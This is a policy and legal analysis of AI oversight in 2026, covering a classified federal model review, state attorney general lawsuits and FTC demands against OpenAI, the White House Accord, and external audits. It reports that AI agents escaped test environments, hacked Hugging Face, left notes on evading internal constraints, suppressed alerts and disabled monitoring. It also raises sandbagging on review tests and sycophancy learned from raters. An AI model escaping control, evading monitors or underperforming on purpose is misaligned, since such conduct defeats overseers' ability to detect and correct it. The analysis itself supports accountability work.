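There are good security reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026), which criticizes the order, accepts that a published benchmark could let adversaries learn which attack methods the government can and cannot detect. A realistic test might also contain unpatched software flaws. And a developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to do badly on them and escape the designation. Developers could game a public checklist too, but a leaked hacking benchmark could also help attackers.

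These reasons do not cover everything the White House has withheld. De Mooy, who also thinks that a security review is reasonable in principle, compares it with export controls. For decades the government has published which products need attention, for example by the length of an encryption key or the performance of computer hardware, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. By analogy it could publish:

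- what kind of ability triggers a review
- when the 30 days start and on what grounds officials may extend them
- which decisions are possible at the end, and how a developer can appeal
- how many models officials have reviewed, how long this took and what they decided

None of these facts would help an attacker break into a computer. The trigger is the hardest of them to publish, because a developer could design a model to stay just below it. De Mooy acknowledges this risk for limits on training compute, and would use a published limit only as an initial filter, alongside tests of dangerous abilities and checks for later changes to the model. The EU and California both publish their compute thresholds despite the risk that companies will try to stay under them.

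De Mooy also wants developers to be free to release a model once the time limit expires, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. If the review of an unusually dangerous and hard-to-assess model ran late, officials could still restrict the model, but only under a law that a court can examine.

Secrecy also makes it difficult to rule out favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing early customers as a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department makes this a practical concern. If officials held back the company's next model, neither its customers nor its competitors could tell whether the reason was a serious danger or the dispute, because the criteria and the results are both classified.

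## Demand letters and lawsuits by American attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

State attorneys general can act without waiting for Congress or a secret federal review, because each enforces a state version of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which covers AI companies like any other business. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general sent a list of safeguards to 13 AI companies. By November 2026, ten states had sued one of those companies, OpenAI.

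### Sixteen safeguards for chatbots

In their letter of 9 December 2025, the state attorneys general (2025) objected to sycophantic and delusional chatbot output. They called an answer sycophantic if it flatters users or confirms what they already believe, and delusional if it is false or misleading, for instance because the chatbot claims to be a real person. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists the signatories, who came from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. California's attorney general did not sign.

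The attorneys general based the list on reported failures. They cited several deaths, including those of the teenagers in the *Garcia* and *Raine* cases, as well as poisonings and hospital stays for psychosis. In one reported conversation, a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from the parents. The attorneys general attributed part of the problem to a training method in which people rate a model's answers, because the model can learn to give answers that please raters instead of true ones.

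They asked for sixteen changes, which fall into four groups:

| Area | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| Before release | Test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional output; publish the results before the launch; report on training data and likely biases; let outsiders evaluate the system and publish their findings without the company's approval |
| After release | Keep a warning permanently on the screen where people type; log incidents publicly and set response times, such as 24 hours for high-risk output; notify users who saw harmful output; recall a product if the company cannot stop the problem |
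| Inside the company | Write policies on harmful output and manipulative design, and train the people who rate answers; name the executives responsible; keep revenue goals out of safety decisions; protect whistleblowers; accept outside audits that regulators can review |
| Children and people in crisis | Block illegal output to children's accounts; match conversations to the user's age; publish a rule on when to alert parents, doctors or the police |

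An outsider could easily check several of these, such as the on-screen warning and the publication of test results before a launch. The central item, "reasonable and appropriate" safety tests, is much vaguer. It has no pass mark, so a company could run a few easy tests and claim to have complied.

The attorneys general referred companies to a recall checklist from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the agency whose playground guidelines helped the family in *Elledge*. A company that runs a chatbot on its own machines can withdraw it within hours, but it can't recall model weights that other people have already downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models.

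The attorneys general wanted each company to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026. They warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking state laws that require them to:

- warn users of risks
- avoid selling defective products
- refrain from unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices
- protect children's privacy online

They added that encouraging someone to commit a crime can itself be a crime, and that giving mental health advice without a licence is illegal. But they cited no general law that requires outside audits or recall procedures, and presented most of the sixteen items as ways to avoid breaking broader laws.

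### What a warning letter can prove

A letter like this has no legal force. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* explains that the letter documents a warning, and compares it with a 2017 letter from attorneys general about opioids.

Suppose that in March 2026 a chatbot tells a teenager to stop taking her medication, and she becomes seriously ill. Three months earlier, 42 attorneys general had described a similar conversation in a letter to the company's lawyers. In a negligence case, the letter would help her family show that the harm was foreseeable. It might also support punitive damages if the company had knowingly left the danger in place, and it would weaken an argument like Wyndham's that the company lacked fair notice of what the law might require.

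The letter is weaker evidence of what a careful company does. The attorneys general were potential plaintiffs writing to potential defendants, and a company could reasonably object that its opponents can't set the standard of care by sending it a list. An expert witness would need other support for each item, such as evidence that several developers already publish their test results before a launch.

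The letter also gave OpenAI no notice of the kind of failure that happened in July 2026, because none of its sixteen items concerns hacking or the security of test environments.

### Florida sues OpenAI and its chief executive

Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies, filed earlier that year, as the first by a state over an AI chatbot. Florida brought the first state suit against OpenAI on 1 June. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had signed the December letter.

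The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company released ChatGPT while suppressing internal safety warnings and concealing serious risks. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also faults OpenAI for advertising ChatGPT for diagnosing mechanical problems and helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, allegedly without disclosing that it can be wrong. Florida says OpenAI failed to respond to internal warnings before release, warn users clearly, or give parents meaningful control over the data ChatGPT collects from children.

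The main statute is Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the ten counts also include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (roughly, unreasonable interference with public health or safety). Uthmeier wants the court to stop the alleged practices, make OpenAI pay damages and give up profits, and impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a judge counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, though nothing so far suggests that a judge would count this way.

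Uthmeier also wants Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to pay personally. Florida is suing Altman for his alleged part in deceiving the public, and claims that he personally approved ChatGPT's features. A shareholder suing him as a director under Delaware law would have to prove bad faith.

Florida's complaint brings no federal claims, but one paragraph cites federal statutes as "standards that inform" what counts as unfair under state law. A later complaint could cite a voluntary checklist in the same way, though a checklist would have less authority than a statute.

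The Florida Attorney General's release also mentions a criminal investigation, which prosecutors opened after reading chats between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI denies any connection, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

*OpenAI Probed By US State AGs On Wide Range Of Topics* (Ranasinghe, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI and that the company was cooperating. OpenAI said it took the coalition's concerns seriously. Tech Jack Solutions cites a more detailed Wall Street Journal report that 42 states had joined and that New York's attorney general had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June, but notes that no official source had confirmed these details.

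### The August letter about Hugging Face

On 3 August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to Altman about the attack on Hugging Face. According to Iowa Attorney General (2026), OpenAI had removed the filters that normally stop its models from attempting high-risk hacking, and then failed to confirm that the test environment was isolated. The company allegedly did not know its agents were responsible until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

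The attorneys general argued that OpenAI was "on notice" because of its own experience. Relying on press reports, they said that an agent had apparently left notes for future versions of itself on how to escape the company's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. They thought OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, but did not say which ones.

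They made three demands:

1. Preserve all relevant documents in eleven categories, including safety procedures for tests, earlier intrusions and staff complaints about safeguards.
2. Make sure that nobody at OpenAI suffers for lawful whistleblowing.
3. Stop all tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking, until OpenAI can show that it runs them responsibly.

The first demand has some legal weight, because a court can punish a company that destroys evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit.

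The third demand is in tension with almost every release checklist. A developer has to test whether its model can hack, and the EU's Code calls for testing the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. If OpenAI had permanently stopped such tests, it would have known less about its models when it released them. The demand makes more sense as a requirement that the developer prove the test environment is secure before running the test.

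The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as "released", but OpenAI was still testing it. A checklist that a company completes only just before launch would have come too late.

Of the fifteen, Alabama was the first known to go further. On 24 August, its attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI about the company's alleged lack of oversight (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

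### Eight suits on one day

Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own state courts. Five of the eight had signed the December letter, and their main allegations closely resemble the concerns it raised. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that a similar use of consumer law had won $942 million from Meta.

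The states allege that OpenAI did not adequately disclose known risks or do enough to protect users, especially children. Free Press Journal reports that several states object to OpenAI presenting ChatGPT as safe for children under 13. All eight states rely on their consumer-protection laws, and the states also claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance. Nebraska also relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages.

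Some also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Katz's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (2026) links this demand to Arkansas. It is the most ambitious request in any of the suits and probably the hardest to win. Harm to teenagers who use a chatbot is a weak basis for an order about AI research. Scientists also have no agreed test for alignment, so a judge could not tell whether OpenAI had met the condition. In practice, the order would either ban the development of these models or lead to the kind of contest between experts that the court in *LabMD* refused to hold.

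OpenAI answered that it had already built protections for teenagers that many competitors lack, including parental controls and break reminders. It also said it wanted rules for the entire industry and "not just one company". It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, about seven months after the deadline in the December letter.

Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said the states would not "hold our breath" for federal legislation. These suits rest on general consumer law, so a federal statute that overrode only state AI laws might not affect them.

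### California's suit over testing

California's suit against OpenAI is the first known state lawsuit about the testing of frontier models rather than a chatbot's conversations. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, and sued on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

In California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI:

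- tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment
- did not monitor them properly, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped
- broke its own internal policies
- assured the public that it had strict controls and constant oversight
- obstructed the state's investigation

He adds that OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The first two allegations describe missing steps. The assurances to the public are the basis for a deception claim much like the FTC's against Eli Lilly.

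Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged conduct, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit also seeks civil penalties.

The title page of California's complaint cites only the state's Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance, not SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and the state can use a breach of another statute to prove a violation. If the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke are in its published safety framework, breaking them would also violate SB 53. The title page does not show whether the state makes this argument in any of the counts.

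The older laws have practical advantages over SB 53. The state enforces SB 53 through penalties, while Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models. Most of the incidents SB 53 covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack on Hugging Face is not known to have hurt anyone. Under public nuisance law, Bonta can argue that the danger itself is enough.

OpenAI's main public reply is that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is a fair point about whom the state chooses to sue, since Anthropic's models also broke into other companies' systems. It is much weaker as a defence, because under Judge Hand's rule from the tug case a careless industry cannot set its own standard of care. OpenAI also says it has published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified the affected organisations,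 and strengthened its safeguards. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company also promised more isolated test environments and more resources for stopping misbehaving models quickly.

If California wins, the judge will still have to write an order, and a general instruction to use "adequate" safeguards would be as hard to enforce as the FTC's order against LabMD. The ten federal practices of October 2026 would be a better starting point. Using them, a court could order OpenAI to define in advance what each agent may do and to check before each test that its monitoring works. The list came out after the July attack, but a court could still use it because an injunction governs future conduct.

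### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC began its own investigation in the summer of 2026. On 14 October, the day the eight states sued, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an Axios report that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and will later send subpoenas to third parties.

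The demands do not accuse either company of breaking the law. If the documents showed that a company had advertised monitoring it did not have, the FTC could bring a deception case like those it has brought since 2002. An unfairness case would be harder, because the agency would have to show that consumers suffered or were likely to suffer substantial injury, and the best-known victim so far is a company, not a consumer.

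It is also uncertain how far the FTC wants to go. Less than a year earlier it had set aside the Rytr order, partly because the order burdened AI innovation. But there it objected to a ban on a product feature that might help others deceive people. A case against a developer for a false promise about its own tests would be much more traditional, and easier to reconcile with the agency's position on innovation.

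### Do the lawsuits discourage disclosure?

Part of California's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The complaint might lead developers' lawyers to advise them to publish less, and other developers would then learn less about failures they could prevent.

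The objection is weak for the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim detected it and went to the FBI, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet. Also, if states declined to sue whenever a company published a report afterwards, a developer could avoid liability for careless testing by publishing a good description of it.

Bonta objects partly to how little OpenAI disclosed. He says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that describe only some of the incidents. According to him, voluntary disclosure left the state unable to judge the danger. OpenAI says its efforts have been "extensive and transparent" and that it will keep sharing information with his office.

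The objection is much stronger for near-misses and for research on supervision. Outsiders would probably never have learned of the suppressed alerts if OpenAI had not reported them. A state could reduce the problem by rewarding disclosure while still punishing careless conduct, as the federal sentencing guidelines do. It could also require companies to report more kinds of incidents, so that staying silent is also risky. California's current reporting duty does this only in part.

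### Where the cases stand

As of late November 2026, no court is known to have ruled on the merits of any of the ten state suits against OpenAI. California's suit is only days old, and OpenAI has responded to it in press statements. British Columbia also sued OpenAI in September, and dozens of private suits against the company are pending. The FTC is not known to have filed a complaint against OpenAI or Anthropic.

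## The White House Accord and the criteria of outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising President Trump that outsiders would check their safety controls. The signing came after the summer's incidents with AI agents and two weeks before eight states sued OpenAI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord is one page long, followed by a page of signatures.

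Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment. They should cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
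3. An independent "external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The Accord sets no penalties, names no supervising agency and creates no certification, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Trump called it morally binding. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies are supposed to develop standards together at regular meetings.

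The Accord also contains no test of whether the controls are good enough. Under the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the outside auditor is to assess whether they are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intended. If a developer intends its monitoring to catch half of all escape attempts, the controls pass when it catches half. California's SB 53 has the same weakness, since it holds each developer to a framework the developer wrote.

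The Accord could still create legal risk for a signatory. The companies declared that these controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", whether or not a law requires them. If a signatory skipped the outside assessment and criminals then used its model against a hospital, the hospital's lawyer could read that statement to the jury, and the company would struggle to argue that an audit was an excessive precaution. A regulator could also treat a broken promise as deceptive, especially if the company had used the Accord to reassure customers.

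### The December deadlines

On 3 December, officials met the companies and set dates for some of the commitments. CNA quotes the White House statement, which lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What the companies should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
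| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The first deadline turns a vague promise into a checklist item, because an outsider can find out on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But the minimum standards aren't due until a month later. In January, a careful auditor could learn how the company works or tell it which standards would be too loose to check. A less careful one might help write the standards and then audit the company against them.

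The dates apply only to hiring the auditor, not to completing or publishing an audit. The wording on the board is weaker still, since a committee could aim to meet, never do so, and still comply.

### Auditor or evaluator

The December statement mentions only an auditor, but the Accord lets companies choose between an auditor and an evaluator. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring stops agents that try to leave a test environment. An evaluator would give an agent a reason to escape and count how often the monitoring stops it. An auditor would check a sample of last year's test records to see whether staff followed the developer's rule that monitoring must be on in every test, and whether they responded to alerts.

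An evaluator and an auditor could each miss what the other would find. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August believed that monitoring had been disconnected in some of the company's earlier tests. An evaluator who tested the monitoring could have found that it worked perfectly without learning of any disconnection. An auditor could find that the records were in perfect order even if the monitor caught nothing. A developer that wants to know whether its controls work needs both an evaluation and an audit, but it can satisfy the Accord's text with only one.

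The Accord also does not define who is qualified for either job, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of vastly different rigour. In one example, an assessor agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. In another, an assessor reviews controls it helped design.

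Avani Desai discloses that she runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments. Her remedies include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation, which would probably bring her firm business. But anyone can confirm the gap she describes by reading the Accord, so her interest matters more for judging her remedies than for her complaint.

### What an audit should cover

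*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed criteria for outside audits eight months before the Accord. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The definition includes both tasks, whereas the Accord puts an "or" between them. The auditor would need deep but secure access to non-public information.

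An audit would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the model
- theft of models or user data
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm

For each of them, the auditor would compare the company's practices with its own policies, with the law and with industry best practice. This is stricter than asking whether controls operate as intended, because a company that followed a weak policy perfectly could still fail.

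The audit would cover the whole company, including models that only its own staff use. An audit limited to products on sale would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers. People who move between auditing and industry, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. A developer could correct factual errors in a draft but should have no undue influence on the conclusions.

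Some of the people who helped write these criteria may end up applying them. The 48 listed authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI later invited in. Such organisations gain influence, and possibly income, if audits become normal. However, not every author endorses every claim, and the strict rules on independence would also bind the authors' employers. The paper warns that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

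### Four levels of assurance

An audit report is more credible when the auditor has taken less on trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

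The right-hand column below applies the levels to an invented release claim: "Our safeguards stop at least 99% of attempts to use this model for break-ins." How the upper levels would work in practice is partly guesswork.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor might report |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mainly about one system | "The safeguards stopped 99% of our attempts on the version the company gave us." |
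| AAL-2 | More confidential material, less of the company's word, and a look at risks across the company | "We also read the test logs and release records, and the company had not left out any bad results we could find." |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems and procedures | "We confirmed for ourselves that customers get the version we tested." |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that would matter | "The company could not have fooled us about this, even if it had tried." |

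The level of assurance is separate from the number of tests. Suppose the auditor makes 100 attempts and the safeguards stop them all. If the safeguards actually let through 1% of attempts, the chance of this result is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the test proves little. With 300 attempts the chance falls to about 5%, which is decent support for the claim, provided the attempts resemble those that criminals would make. But even after 10,000 attempts, an auditor at AAL-1 would still have to trust that the company had supplied the same version it sells.

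The finding can also go out of date quickly. If the developer changes its filters two weeks later, nobody knows whether the 99% still holds. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically once a key assumption fails. They would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring, and add a review after a major release or a serious incident.

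A stated level would help the jury in the hospital's lawsuit. Without one, the developer could describe a week of testing as "an independent audit" even though it had chosen the version tested, and the hospital's expert would have to find out how much of the audit relied on the developer's own claims.

### OpenAI's four agreements

The best-documented outside assessments since the Accord are OpenAI's. In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Ten days after his pledge, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, one of which gives a company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

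OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. It said they supported its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The announcements that the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* show that the terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | Question | Time and access | Publication |
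|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would the safeguards notice? | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, test results and staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material |
| METR | Did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run in ways its own checks missed? | Model versions from that run, and samples of its training and monitoring records | Findings after OpenAI removes confidential information |
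| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good enough, and do they cover enough? | Six weeks, with selected models, the tests, their results and some researchers | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how can OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some lessons made public |

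(In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of the company's monitoring, but they were still negotiating its scope.)

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, endangers security or exposes intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publicly explain how the missing material weakens its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule is well designed because it prevents OpenAI from hiding that it blocked evidence.

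The terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI improve on some earlier ones. OpenAI can ask for redactions but has no general right to approve the conclusions. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published account, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of it.

Less is known about money. The press accounts of the agreements mention no fees. METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given the group access to models and free use of them, which is valuable even without payment. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* contains protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes, so the company has at least addressed some of the subjects Brundage and colleagues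 raised.

Goodfire is the least suited to be an independent assessor, because its researchers will help OpenAI debug training and improve its models. That work is useful, but if Goodfire later judged whether the improvements were adequate, it would be in the position Desai warns about.

### How far the access falls short

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, pointing out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

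Restricting assessors to approved interviewees matters most when they are trying to find out what a company has left out of its documents. If an engineer knows that monitoring was off during a test, an assessor who can't interview that engineer may never hear about it. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also points out that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet.

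Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the terms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. According to Zvi, OpenAI said it fired the three for some form of improper information-sharing in an outside safety collaboration. They may hold a grudge, but they also have inside knowledge of how the earlier investigation worked. Whatever the reason for the firings, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

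Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The article also describes a shortage of people to read the documents, which better access alone would not solve. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

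By the standards of *Frontier AI Auditing*, the agreements probably go beyond AAL-1 on a few narrow questions. Apollo, for example, will see training records that a company would normally keep private. But AAL-2 also requires a broad look at risks across the company, and each of the four agreements covers a limited subject. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour by a developer's models, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it agreed to less than that.

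The agreements also leave out the core of an audit, since, as Zvi observes, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027, comes closest, since it would cover how test results affect decisions about releasing models. The evaluators OpenAI has hired are enough under the Accord's text, but if officials take the December wording literally, the company still needs an auditor by 31 December.

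### The other signatories

According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, the idea of embedded evaluators came from Anthropic, and OpenAI appears to be the first company to carry it out. The other signatories' known work with outsiders mostly predates the Accord.

Anthropic's earlier work with METR was in some respects closer to auditing than OpenAI's new agreements. Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's own reports on automated research and on the risk of its models sabotaging work, checking whether the company's evidence supported its claims. METR also tried to get past the monitoring that Anthropic uses for its internal agents. In May, Meta let Apollo Research test its model Muse Spark for sabotage and deception, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*. This was a more conventional evaluation of a single model.

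On the fourth layer, OpenAI already had a board committee with real powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, quotes testimony by Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and that its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions. Kolter also said that nobody had resisted. The group finds this encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in. Records of those occasions would help directors who later had to show a Delaware court that they had responded to warnings.

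### Who should write the criteria

Developers currently write much of the guidance on how outsiders should assess them. OpenAI described its approach in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) and then published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which it hoped would inform future standards. The Accord continues this pattern because it leaves the standards to be worked out in meetings between the signatories.

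In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a separate standards body instead, based on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Developers would fund the body, but independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking, biological dangers and deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. TechCentral reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI reacted favourably.

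Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in June for a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with statutory power to block unsafe models. He and Hassabis agree that outsiders should test models before release and that this testing should eventually be mandatory, but they disagree about who should hold the authority.

By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Stan's account relies on reporting by The Information that her outlet had not verified. The companies had reportedly wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The body would set standards for testing before release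 and for incident reports, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody had yet explained how it would enforce the standards.

The comparison with FINRA is much weaker for this version. Stockbrokers can't ignore FINRA because the government backs it, but a developer that failed the Authority's tests might be able to release its model anyway. The power to certify auditors is also worrying. If developers fund the body that decides who may audit them, an auditor known for harsh findings has reason to fear losing its certificate.

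Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects to voluntary schemes in general. He points to international bodies on banking and money laundering, which worked because countries and banks that ignored them faced serious consequences. Without such consequences, he says, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". This is somewhat too strong, since a voluntary list can influence a court or be written into a contract, though perhaps too slowly to stop a developer about to release a dangerous model.

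The industry also has a reasonable argument for a body of its own. Developers know the most about how their models fail, and they can change a test in weeks. After the export-control shutdown of Anthropic's models and the secret review of new ones, companies also have reason to distrust a federal gatekeeper. But the government could still impose export controls if there were an industry body, and a statute could require an agency to publish its criteria and let companies appeal. The main obstacle to Amodei's plan is political. Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior AI adviser, had said there would be no Food and Drug Administration for AI.

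Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a non-profit body would write standards for auditors and could revoke their accreditation, while the government would give final approval to the standards. They model this body on the board that has overseen the auditors of listed American companies since the Enron scandal. Private experts could then revise the technical details quickly, and developers would not have the final say on who may audit them. But the body would oversee only auditors, so someone else would still have to stop a developer that ignored a bad audit report.

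State law may settle part of the question first, because Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 and California is setting up a register of auditors. At the federal level, a new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days after its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That falls at the beginning of February 2027, a day after the deadline for the first board reviews. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

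### The Paris call

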